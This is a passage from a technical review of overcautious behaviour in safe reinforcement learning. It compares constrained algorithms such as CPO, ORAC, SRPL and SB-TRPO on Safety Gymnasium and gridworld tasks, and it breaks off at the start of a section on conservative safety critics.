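WCSAC was clearly not paralysed. On PointGoal1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, its return was 4% lower than the risk-neutral agent's, and the CVaR of its cost was about two thirds lower. The largest drop in return was 31%, on PointButton1 at $\alpha = 0.25$. Some of this drop may be due to caution, since SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was well above the limit on both tasks.

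These results don't suggest that WCSAC's critics generally overestimate cost. With the older method, which was used in the maze, the CVaR of cost at $\alpha = 0.5$ was 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1. Both exceed the limit, so if anything the agent was not cautious enough.

ORAC's advantage was also smaller and less consistent than in the maze. On PointButton1 at $\alpha = 0.25$, its return was 1.1 points higher than WCSAC's, but returns varied by more than three points between runs. With only two cost critics, as in the maze, WCSAC had the higher return, 11.8 to 9.8. With eight, ORAC did, 12.7 to 6.7. These last two comparisons used only four runs per agent.

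McCarthy and colleagues also tested the agents in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent controls a building's temperature while limiting its demand on the electricity grid. Random power cuts force the building to rely on solar power and its battery. The cost measures departures from the desired temperature over a month, and the limit is 720. At $\alpha = 0.05$, WCSAC brought the CVaR down to 700, but its reward was −1,418, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian. ORAC's reward was −1,299, with a CVaR of 703.

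WCSAC's agent still controlled the temperature, keeping it closer to the target than SAC-Lagrangian did. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost of 773 exceeded the limit, so its reward isn't a fair measure of what a compliant agent could earn. ORAC complied with the limit and did somewhat better than WCSAC, but it recovered only about 15% of the lost reward. The rest of the loss may be unavoidable when preparing for power cuts, or both agents may have missed a better policy.

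### Later tests of optimistic exploration

Optimistic exploration does not always prevent overcaution. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tested an ORAC-style agent in a driving simulator. In the overtaking task, the car has to pass a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway and reach its goal within 60 seconds. A collision has a cost of 10, and the cost limit is 0.01. The agent ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test drives.

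These delays did not make the agent safer overall. It collided or left the road in 100 of the drives, compared with 103 for Li and colleagues' own agent, COX-Q, which never ran out of time. Since COX-Q had almost the same accident rate without the delays, true risk is a poor explanation for them.

The two agents used the same type of critic but explored differently. When the limit is close to zero, the agent is nearly always over it, so ORAC's rule puts a heavy weight on reducing cost. COX-Q adds the condition that, when the predicted cost is above the limit, the shift in the agent's action must not lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost.

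For example, suppose an action has two components, and the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the cost gradient is (3, 1). With a weight of 1 on cost, and ignoring differences in variance between the components, ORAC moves in the direction (1, 0) − (3, 1) = (−2, −1), which lowers both cost and reward. COX-Q removes the part that reduces reward and moves in the direction (0, −1), which still lowers cost. Li and colleagues credit this rule with preventing the overcautious driving. But they trained each agent only once and built their own version of ORAC because its code was not available, so the 887 timeouts may not be typical of the original algorithm.

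Optimism also led to more accidents during training. The ORAC-style agent had 3,215 unsafe events in the overtaking task, compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

Li and colleagues removed optimistic exploration from COX-Q and got similar results on Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks. They found that the critics underestimated cost early in training, and concluded that this was a bigger problem than exploration. In the maze, McCarthy and colleagues suspect the opposite error, an overestimate of cost.

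Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, adapted ORAC and tested its parts separately on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots with a speed limit. The full agent kept the CVaR of its cost within the limit while still earning a high return. It also did so without optimistic exploration, or with an ordinary average-cost critic in place of the CVaR critic, so neither part was necessary on these tasks.

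Tetteh and Fleming had less success on PointGoal1, using the standard 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. They tried four ways of making the constraint stricter, including a quantile-based CVaR critic. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. They suggest that the hazards may lie in places the robot needs to pass through, which would make it hard to penalise danger without penalising progress. A robot that stalls inside a hazard also keeps adding cost at every step, so stopping is safe only outside the hazards.

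## An agent that oscillates beside its starting point after early failures

McCarthy and colleagues suspected that their agent overestimated the cost of the safe path, but they reported no predictions that could confirm this. The evidence from the island grid is better because, in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues examined the values their stuck agent had learned and trained a second agent that differed only in the information it had about the danger.

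### Four maps and no way to stand still

The task, Island Navigation, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). A robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island to a goal cell. Entering the water ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 100 steps.

Moves in this grid are deterministic and the route is short, so an agent could memorise it. To prevent this, Mani and colleagues made four maps with different starting points, goals and water cells, and each episode uses one at random. The agent sees an image of the whole grid. It gets a heavy penalty for entering the water and a reward only for reaching the goal.

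They trained a DQN agent, whose neural network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each move, meaning the discounted return that should follow it. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training shifts the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The penalty and the goal reward both enter through $r$, so a single number has to represent both.

The agent explored at first but soon began to oscillate near its starting point. It could only move left, right, up or down, so oscillating was about as close as it could get to standing still. Its value estimates were low for every cell.

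The second agent reached the goal because it was also given its Manhattan distance to the nearest water, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to get there. This agent learned low values for cells one step from the water and high values for cells three steps away.

The record of visited cells probably exaggerates how often the first agent oscillated. An oscillating episode adds 100 visits, while an episode that ends after ten steps, at the goal or in the water, adds only ten. An agent that oscillated in one episode out of ten would spend more than half of its steps oscillating. The low average return confirms that the agent did badly, but it may have failed in some episodes by entering the water instead of oscillating.

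Mani and colleagues also trained two variants of DQN that model uncertainty. C51 learns a distribution over returns, and Bootstrapped DQN trains several value estimates whose disagreement reflects what the agent has yet to learn. However, they discuss only the plain DQN agents and draw no conclusion about whether either variant helped. Bootstrapped DQN would be the more useful comparison because it is designed to explore more thoroughly. If it reached the goal without knowing the distance to the water, the plain agent's main problem was probably a lack of successes to learn from.

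### What the low values could mean

The agent's caution was not justified, because the right path never touches the water and the informed agent found such a path on the same maps. A cost-first update can't be the cause, because DQN has no separate cost signal. The remaining explanations are a mistaken estimate of danger or a missing learning signal.

Mani and colleagues conclude that the agent overestimated the risk everywhere. Their comparison supports this to some extent, since the second agent had more information but faced the same water. However, a low value can also mean that the agent doesn't expect to reach the goal. If the goal is worth +50 and the water −50, for example, a value of zero could mean that the agent expects neither outcome, or that it expects each half the time. An agent that had learned exactly where the water was but had never found the goal would also have uniformly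 low values, at about zero.

The size of the estimates could help separate the two explanations. If steps carry no penalty, walking safely back and forth has a value of zero, so estimates well below zero would mean that the agent predicts it will enter the water. This check doesn't work in the original task, which deducts a point per step, because safe walking also has a negative value there. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Leike and colleagues used, a hundred safe steps have a value of about −63. Counting how often the agent reached the goal before it began to oscillate would be a more direct check.

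How DQN learns gives some support to the idea of a spurious estimate. If an agent kept a separate table entry for every move in every cell, stepping into the water would lower the value of only that move. The maximum in the update would ignore it as long as the cell had a better move, so the penalty would never spread inland. But DQN uses the same network weights for all cells, and the images for two neighbouring cells differ only in the agent's position, so a large penalty at the shore can also lower the estimates for safe cells. This would also explain why the distance helped, since it gives the network an easy way to tell the shore from the interior.

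Early failures don't always have this effect. Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the original map: Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and A2C, an actor-critic method. Both solved it within a million steps without using the distance to the water, although they stepped into the water more than 100 times. They had only one map to learn, and Rainbow's share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over 900,000 steps, which made it hard to settle early. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs for each agent, mainly because A2C was unstable, so their results could omit up to five frozen runs per agent.

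### Why a bad start can last

An agent that avoids an action stops collecting the data that could correct its estimate of that action's value. Suppose an agent can either stay, for a reward of 0, or cross, for a reward of +10 in 90% of attempts and −50 in the other 10%. Crossing yields +4 on average, so it is the better choice. The agent starts by crossing and keeps a running average of the rewards from crossing. It then crosses whenever this average is above zero, except that in 5% of episodes it picks one of the two actions at random. This is an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.05.

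If any of the first six crossings fails, the average drops to zero or below and the agent stops crossing. The chance of this is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%.

If the first crossing fails, the agent from then on crosses only when a random choice makes it do so, which happens in one episode out of 40. It needs another 15 crossings on average to bring the running average above zero, which takes about 600 episodes. An agent that overestimates the value of crossing will cross in 97.5% of episodes, so it collects corrective data 39 times as fast.

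Denrell (2024) studies this asymmetry, called the Hot Stove Effect, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner that chooses options that look good and avoids those that look bad will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Denrell proves that the bias remains even if the learner keeps trying the worse-looking option, only less often.

The result can look like risk aversion. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) considers a choice between a safe lever that always gives 0 and a risky one that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, and nothing in the ε-greedy rule refers to risk. But if random choices become rarer over time and never stop, the probability that the agent chooses the safe lever approaches 1. This happens because the agent rarely pulls the risky lever after a run of bad rewards, so its estimate of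 that lever stays low, whereas after a run of good rewards it keeps pulling and the estimate soon changes again. If the risky lever is better on average, the agent eventually learns to prefer it, although in simulations the bias lasted a long time.

Haupt and Narayanan restore risk neutrality by adding a bonus to each action's average,

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a(t)}},$$

where $N_a(t)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ by round $t$, and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus grows while an action goes untried, until the agent tries it again. ORAC's optimism about uncertain actions in the Guarded Maze follows the same principle.

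Avoidance is harder to undo on a map than with two levers, because the agent has to explore for several steps in a row. If an agent moves in one of four directions at random 5% of the time, it makes a particular random move in 1.25% of steps. It makes three particular random moves in a row about twice in a million attempts. If the random moves are not consecutive, its preferred moves between them may take it back to where it was.

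These results apply to agents that average each action's payoffs separately. On the island, the same move from the same cell always has the same result, so no payoff is unlucky. The results can explain why a low estimate would persist there, but the shared network is a likelier explanation of how it arose.

### Data that the agent cannot use

Mani and colleagues attribute the conservative behaviour partly to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues introduced the term in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their most extreme demonstration, a SAC agent learning to make a four-legged robot run collected 100 data points and then updated its networks 100,000 times on them. It then trained normally, but still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later.

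Primacy bias is a different problem from self-confirming avoidance. Nikishin and colleagues trained another agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored data to an agent with fresh networks, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from it, whereas an agent that avoids an action never collects data on that action. The same experiment would be useful on the island, because if a fresh DQN learned to reach the goal from the stuck agent's data, the problem would be in the stuck agent's network.

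The closest available evidence comes from resets, which Nikishin and colleagues propose as a remedy. A reset periodically replaces some or all of the agent's network weights with random ones but keeps its stored data. When Mani and colleagues tried this with DQN, the agent failed significantly more often during training and performed hardly any better. Fresh networks should have learned quickly from stored successes, so this result suggests that the data contained too few. However, each reset also erases what the agent has learned about the water, and the resulting failures may have brought the problem back.

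Mani and colleagues also point to AdroitHandPen, a task in which a simulated hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. When they trained CPO with lower cost limits, the hand dropped the pen less often but learned less of the task, and at a limit of 0.01 it didn't move. They attribute this to penalties early in training. But the limit applies throughout, and at 0.01 it allows only one drop in 100 episodes. The hand may have stopped because the limit was so strict, regardless of when the failures occurred.

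### Predicting the number of steps to danger

Most tasks don't come with a true distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to predict one, a method they call Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL). After each episode, SRPL labels every state with the number of actions the agent took before it next incurred a cost. If the robot enters a hazard at step 50, for example, the label for step 38 is 12. If the whole episode is safe, every state gets the maximum label $H$, which is 80 steps for the Point robot.

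The network, called the steps-to-cost model, outputs a probability $S_t(s)$ for each possible number of steps $t$, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}[\delta(s)=t]\,\log S_t(s),$$

where $\delta(s)$ is the label. In practice, the model groups the steps into bins of four. The agent receives these probabilities as extra inputs alongside its normal observation, and its reward, cost and cost limit don't change.

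This training does not use reward, so the model separates danger from the chance of reaching the goal, unlike DQN's value estimates on the island. The labels still depend on where the agent goes, whereas the true distance to the water did not. An agent that oscillates between two safe cells keeps adding evidence that those cells are safe and learns nothing new about the cells it avoids. The model also learns from earlier policies' episodes, which helps for a while, but it discards the oldest ones when its storage is full.

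### A higher return with fewer violations

Mani and colleagues added SRPL to several constrained algorithms and tested them on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with a cost limit of 10. CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost, TRPO-PID adjusts a Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller, and SauteRL tells the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. In each cell below, the first number is for the plain algorithm and the second is with SRPL:

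| Algorithm | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost rate | PointButton1 return | PointButton1 cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 | 0.91 → 2.21 | 1.64 → 1.53 |
| CRPO | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.58 → 1.51 | 1.47 → 3.12 | 1.58 → 1.53 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 → 7.31 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 0.15 → 1.38 | 1.13 → 1.08 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 → 4.46 | 1.08 → 1.05 | −1.45 → −1.01 | 1.09 → 1.04 |

The cost rate is the average cost per 100 training steps. CPO's rate of 1.61 is therefore about 16 per 1,000-step episode, and the limit of 10 per episode is a rate of 1.00.

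On PointGoal1, adding SRPL raised CPO's return by 86% and lowered its cost rate by 7%. If the published margins are standard deviations over five runs, the gain in return is about three standard errors and the reduction in cost about two. If safety had required the low return, a higher return should have come with more violations. It came with fewer, so plain CPO was giving up reward unnecessarily. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the return describes the end of training and the cost rate covers all of it. The final SRPL policy may not have been safer than the final CPO policy.

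It's also doubtful that the plain CPO agent was too cautious. It incurred more cost than the SRPL agent and exceeded the limit on average over training, which suggests that it was bad at avoiding hazards. Better information about danger would help such an agent too, since a robot that recognises hazards can avoid them without giving up its route to the goal.

The results with different sensors also suggest clumsiness. The robot normally uses lidar, which measures distances to objects, but Mani and colleagues also tried depth images and colour images, which are harder to interpret. CPO's return on PointGoal1 fell from 6.45 with lidar (slightly higher than the figure in the main comparison) to 3.78 with depth images and 2.54 with colour images. Its cost rate rose from 1.61 to 1.91 and 2.00 respectively. If the images had mainly made the agent overestimate danger, its cost rate should have fallen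 along with its return.

TRPO-PID is a better candidate for excess caution. On PointGoal1, its cost rate was close to the limit, but its return was less than half of CPO's. Adding SRPL more than doubled its return and hardly changed its cost rate, so it could have earned much more at the same level of risk. Even so, without SRPL the agent may have used up its cost allowance on unnecessary contact with hazards, leaving less room for useful movement, rather than overestimated the cost of its actions.

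Another experiment by Mani and colleagues makes it less likely that the main problem is an error in expected cost. They replaced the steps-to-cost model with a single number, the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state under the current policy. This did not improve CPO's performance, they explain, because CPO's cost critic already captures this information. A distribution over the number of steps to cost did help, even when it was learned only from the current policy, and it helped more when the model also learned from earlier policies.

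## Constrained agents on Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of zero

With a cost limit of zero, a single step inside a hazard breaks the constraint, whereas a limit of 10 or 25 allows a robot some mistakes while it learns. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that zero is the right limit when any violation would be a catastrophe, such as a robot colliding with a person. They trained ten existing constrained algorithms and their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, at this limit. On the level-2 goal task, several of the existing algorithms produced robots that moved away from the goal.

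### Negative returns and remaining violations

Each agent trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The existing algorithms used the default settings of a public code library, apart from the cost limit. The four in the table below build on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which restricts how far one update can change the policy. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier, and C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, reshapes the permitted region to contain only safe policies.

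Point Goal is the level-2 goal task for the Point robot. In Car Circle, which proved easier, a car earns reward by driving quickly around a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a marked area.

| Agent | Point Goal return | Point Goal cost | Episodes without a violation | Car Circle return | Car Circle cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% |
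| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | 0.56 | 3.9 | 97% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 13 | 18 | 81% |

CPO's return of −1.5 on Point Goal means that its robot made net movement away from the goal.

This caution did make the robot somewhat safer. CPO's robot broke the constraint in 14% of its episodes and SB-TRPO's in 32%, a large gap compared with the variation between runs. But when CPO's robot did break the constraint, it spent no fewer steps doing so. Dividing the average cost by the share of episodes with a violation gives about 66 unsafe steps per such episode for CPO and 56 for SB-TRPO.

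On the level-2 pushing task for the Point robot, caution improved safety much less. CPO's return was −1.6 and SB-TRPO's was 0.43, but 77% of CPO's episodes and 79% of SB-TRPO's were free of violations. CPO's average cost was somewhat lower (5.8 against 8.0), although both figures varied widely between runs.

With a limit of zero, inaction can be justified if every policy that makes progress carries some risk. No agent reached zero cost on Point Goal, so these results can't show whether a useful and perfectly safe policy exists there. But the hazards don't move, so a robot that stood still outside them would have done better than CPO on both counts, with a return of about 0 and no cost.

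One reason the robot didn't stand still may be that its actions always contain random noise. Its policy uses the same amount of noise in every state, so the robot cannot become steadier near a hazard, and leaving the area is a sensible way to cut cost. This explanation fits what Wagner and colleagues saw in videos of the car version of the task, where CPO and C-TRPO avoided the region containing the goals and obstacles.

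The result of the existence test is clearer on Car Circle. SB-TRPO earned almost eight times CPO's return there, with a lower average cost and the same share of violation-free episodes. In the videos, the CPO and C-TRPO cars drove back and forth near the centre of the circle, which was not necessary for safety.

### An update that ignores reward

CPO normally looks for the highest return among nearby policies that meet the limit:

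$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le 0, \quad D(\pi_k, \pi) \le \delta.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed in one update. If no policy within this distance meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step:

$$\min_\pi J_C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi_k, \pi) \le \delta.$$

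The return $J_R$ no longer appears in the problem, which makes this a cost-first update. Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show that such an update can lock in a poor policy even when every cost is known exactly.

The agent starts in state $s_0$. Action $a$ takes it to $s_1$, which it must visit to earn any reward, and action $b$ avoids $s_1$. In $s_1$, action $a$ incurs a cost and action $b$ is safe. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses $a$ in $s_0$, and $q$ the probability that it chooses $a$ in $s_1$. If we ignore discounting and set both the reward and the cost to 1, the return is at most $p$ and the expected cost is $pq$. The best policy has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the agent always visits $s_1$ and takes the safe action there.

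Recovery steps never lead to this policy. If a step raised $p$, another step could make the same change to $q$ without changing $p$, and it would have a lower cost and change the policy less. The step that minimises cost therefore never raises $p$, so the return can never exceed the agent's initial probability of visiting $s_1$.

In fact $p$ falls. For very small steps, the recovery update keeps the quantity

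$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-q)$$

constant as $q$ shrinks towards zero. An agent that starts with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.5$ ends with $p$ at about 33%. If it initially makes the unsafe choice in $s_1$ 90% of the time, $p$ ends at about 9%, and if it does so only 10% of the time, $p$ ends at about 47%. The clumsier the untrained agent is in $s_1$, the more thoroughly it learns to stay away, although $s_1$ would have become safe anyway once $q$ was small.

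Recovery also never ends in this example, because $q$ gets close to zero without reaching it. Under the KL measure, a policy that drops an action completely is infinitely far from one that still takes it sometimes. With a limit slightly above zero, such as 0.01, CPO would return to its normal update once $pq$ fell below the limit, and it could then raise $p$ while continuing to lower $q$.

### Evidence that CPO was stuck in recovery

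To see whether the robots had a similar problem, Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each policy update and the reward gradient, the direction that raises return fastest. For small steps, an update raises the return if the angle is below 90° and lowers it if the angle is above 90°. On Car Circle, the angles were mostly around or above 90° for CPO and C-TRPO, and mostly between 60° and 70° for SB-TRPO.

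An update that does not depend on reward should produce an angle near 90°, because the policy network for this task has about 7,000 weights, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are nearly always within about two degrees of a right angle.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that CPO and C-TRPO spent considerable time in recovery. They don't report how many updates were recovery steps, but a rough calculation for Point Goal supports their conclusion. Each batch contained 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of the usual length. Even at the end of training, when 86% of CPO's episodes had no violations, only about 5% of batches would have had none. In the other 95%, the measured cost would have been above zero, and CPO would have taken a recovery step unless it estimated that some nearby policy could eliminate the cost.

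The same calculation works less well for Car Circle. With 99% of episodes free of violations, about 82% of batches would have no cost. CPO should therefore usually have been able to optimize reward by the end of training, but it earned only 0.96.

Recovery steps earlier in training may have started the problem, and something else may have sustained it. Wagner and colleagues note that CPO's normal updates can also become very restricted or shrink to almost nothing in difficult environments. The cars may have lacked a learning signal too, because a car that only moves back and forth near the centre rarely receives the reward for circling. Wagner and colleagues report that the CPO and C-TRPO cars had not fully learned to connect circling with reward.

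### Why CPO succeeded with a hopping robot

A cost limit of zero did not paralyse CPO on every task. In Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot earns reward by moving forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. CPO's return was 880, slightly above SB-TRPO's 860, and its measured cost was zero.

Other experiments with Hopper had the opposite result. For *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, two other walking robots and the pen-turning hand, counting a fall or a dropped pen as a failure. With a limit of zero, the agents rarely failed but learned nothing about the task. The researchers instead used a limit of 0.1 for their main experiments, which permits one failure in ten episodes.

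The example with $s_0$ and $s_1$ suggests why the two versions of Hopper might differ. An untrained Hopper is probably too slow to break a speed limit, so when speed is the danger, the agent can start within the cost limit and learn to hop using the normal update. But an untrained Hopper also falls over almost at once, so if falls are what the cost measures, it starts far over the limit and has to learn to avoid them before reward has much influence. The two studies also used different code and settings, so testing this explanation directly would require training one algorithm on both versions.

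Hopper Velocity also provides the study's clearest case of unjustified caution. C-TRPO's return was 4.2 with almost no cost, while CPO's was 880 with no cost. A persistent recovery phase probably does not explain the low return, because C-TRPO's robot was already meeting the limit in practically every episode. C-TRPO keeps policies away from the edge of the safe region, and with a limit of zero, every safe policy is on that edge. This may have left the algorithm almost unable to change its policy.

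### Asking for part of the possible cost reduction

SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) has no separate recovery phase. At each update, it computes the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fraction $\beta$ of it. The agent can use the rest of the permitted change to raise reward. Wagner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.75 for all tasks.

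In practice, the algorithm computes the best step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for reducing cost, $\Delta_c$, and then mixes them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c.$$

SB-TRPO chooses the smallest $\mu$ that achieves the required cost reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the required reduction is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The mixture changes cost by $(1-\mu) - 2\mu = 1 - 3\mu$, so $\mu$ has to be about 0.83, and the agent takes 83% of the cost step and 17% of the reward step. If the reward step already lowered cost by 1.5 or more, $\mu$ would be zero and the agent would take the full reward step. With $\beta = 1$, every update would have to achieve the largest possible cost reduction, as a recovery step does.

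In the two-state example, the idealised version of this update escapes the trap because it doesn't have to use the whole permitted change to cut cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that in any finite problem with exact costs and rewards, it converges to the lowest achievable cost and, if $\beta$ is below 1, to the best return at that cost. The practical version has a weaker guarantee. It improves both reward and cost if the steps are small enough and the cost step doesn't reduce reward.

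CPO relies on learned critics to judge which actions are costly, whereas the main version of SB-TRPO uses the costs and rewards that actually followed each action. This difference could also explain SB-TRPO's better results, if CPO's critics exaggerated danger and paralysed it.

Wagner and colleagues also trained a version of SB-TRPO with critics, using the same critic settings as CPO. They compared it with the original, which has no critics, on "safe reward", the average return over all episodes when any episode with a violation counts as zero. On Point Goal, the version with critics had a safe reward of 5.0 and 51% violation-free episodes, compared with 1.6 and 68% for the original. The version with critics was therefore less cautious, which is hard to explain if critics generally exaggerate danger. When Wagner and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.8, the version with critics had almost the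 same results as the original.

Swimmer Velocity, a speed-limit task for a swimming robot, is an exception. At $\beta = 0.75$, the version with critics had no violations but a safe reward of only 0.67, compared with 48 for the version without them. Strictness can't explain this, because its safe reward rose to 18 at the stricter setting of $\beta = 0.8$. Individual runs varied widely around both averages, so it's hard to say how much the critics contributed.

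SB-TRPO does not fully solve the safety problem either. Its robot still broke the constraint in almost a third of Point Goal episodes. Wagner and colleagues think that sparse cost signals and noisy gradients limit all the algorithms on the harder tasks, and they recommend additional safeguards when deploying such an agent.

### A multiplier that cannot fall

TRPO-Lagrangian has no recovery step, but a limit of zero changes the behaviour of its multiplier. With $d = 0$, the usual rule becomes

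$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,J_C(\pi).$$

With a cost limit of zero, $\lambda$ can never fall, because cost is never negative. The penalty stays at the highest value it has reached even if the robot incurs no further cost, whereas under a limit of 25 it would shrink.

Wagner and colleagues started the multiplier at 0.001, the same low value as in the Doggo experiment. With their optimiser and a learning rate of 0.035, the multiplier could rise by about 0.035 per update while the cost stayed above the limit, reaching about 35 after 1,000 updates. At that level, one unsafe step outweighs 35 points of return, nearly five times the highest return any agent achieved on Point Goal.

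Wagner and colleagues did not publish the values the multiplier reached, and the results varied by task and policy update. TRPO-Lagrangian barely made progress on Point Goal, but it had the highest return of any agent on Car Circle. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the same multiplier settings with a different policy update, had a return of 2.8 on Point Goal at a cost of 42. A multiplier that can't fall makes it harder for an agent to recover from excessive caution, but it doesn't make the agent cautious in every task.

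A limit just above zero can have nearly the same effect. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with limits between 0.1% and 5% on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. In two of the tasks, an agent has to cross a 20-by-20 grid containing lava, with a limit of 1%. Both algorithms appeared to learn the constraint in all the tasks but had trouble earning the reward.

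PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 10, while the reward for reaching the goal was 1. Training on the lava grids lasted 200,000 steps in batches of 2,048, or about 98 updates. Even if the agent had never incurred a cost and every update had lowered the multiplier by 0.035, the learning rate in the SB-TRPO study, the multiplier would still have been above 6 at the end of training.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a policy that reaches the goal within the limit on these grids, using a method they call a probabilistic shield. The method requires knowing in advance how the agent's actions can lead to danger, and uses this knowledge to compute the lowest achievable probability of an accident from every state. The agent starts with a risk allowance equal to the limit, and before each move it divides this allowance among the states it might reach next.

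Suppose the agent has an allowance of 1%, and a move leads with equal probability to a state with no unavoidable risk or to one with an unavoidable risk of 1.5%. The average unavoidable risk is 0.75%, so the shield permits the move. The agent could give the first state an allowance of 0 and the second an allowance of 2%, which average 1%. If the second state's unavoidable risk were 3%, the average would be 1.5% and the shield would block the move.

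Within these restrictions, an ordinary PPO agent learning from reward alone reached a return of almost 1 on both lava grids and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The actual risk therefore doesn't explain why the other agents failed to earn the reward. The shield removes the multiplier and the recovery step, but it also gives the agent exact information about danger, so we can't tell from its success which of these changes mattered.

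Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian may be slow to converge when the limit is strict. They repeated the experiments with a much looser limit of 50%. CPO then found the best policy on two of the simpler tasks. Neither algorithm converged on the lava grids within a million steps, so the strict limit is at most part of the problem on those grids.

### What happens when the limit rises to 15

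Wagner and colleagues also retrained four of the existing algorithms with a limit of 15. One was RCPO, an early method that adjusts its multiplier more slowly than its policy. For Point Goal, they report the following safe rewards:

| Agent | Safe reward, limit 0 | Episodes without a violation, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Episodes without a violation, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 0.29 | 69% |
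| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% | 1.2 | 66% |
| RCPO | −0.01 | 85% | 1.0 | 71% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | −0.18 | 82% |

Safe reward overstates the performance of an agent that moves away from the goal, because a violation replaces its negative return with zero. Even so, the first three agents clearly stopped retreating and made some progress, though more of their episodes had violations. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while its share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 54%.

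These changes fit both mechanisms, since a limit of 15 lets CPO leave recovery and lets a multiplier fall. However, the looser limit also permits riskier behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate either mechanism. TRPO-Lagrangian's result is harder to explain. Its robot still made no progress on Point Goal even though its multiplier could now fall, so a multiplier that can only rise was not the only obstacle.

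With the higher limit, C-TRPO came close to SB-TRPO on Point Goal, where SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6 and no violations in 68% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues object to raising the limit as a simpler alternative to changing the algorithm, because the right limit differs too much between tasks. They estimate that agents need to incur a cost of around 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on the pushing task for Point, and well below 1 on the circle and speed-limit tasks. On Swimmer Velocity, all four algorithms had violations in at least 99% of episodes with a limit of 15.

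Reward may also become more sensitive to the cost limit as the limit gets stricter. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35 on *CRAX*, a faster benchmark modelled partly on Safety Gymnasium. Reward fell much more when they lowered the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they raised the limit from 25 to 35. They did not test limits below 15, so the results don't show whether the loss of reward keeps growing as the limit approaches zero.

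Some of the lost reward may be due to poorly tuned general settings rather than to how an algorithm handles cost. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one general PPO setting, which controls how far the policy can move in an update, from 0.3 to 0.1. On their pushing task, this raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two related algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Wagner and colleagues used default settings for the existing algorithms, so better tuning might also have helped some of their agents, even with a cost limit of zero.

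## How far learned cost critics err, and in which direction

Wagner and colleagues' comparison of SB-TRPO with and without critics gave little sign that critics generally exaggerate danger, but it recorded only how the agents behaved, not what their critics predicted. Deliberately causing exaggerated predictions is another way to learn how they affect an agent. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built a critic meant to overestimate danger so that the agent has fewer catastrophic failures during training.

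### A critic that exaggerates on purpose

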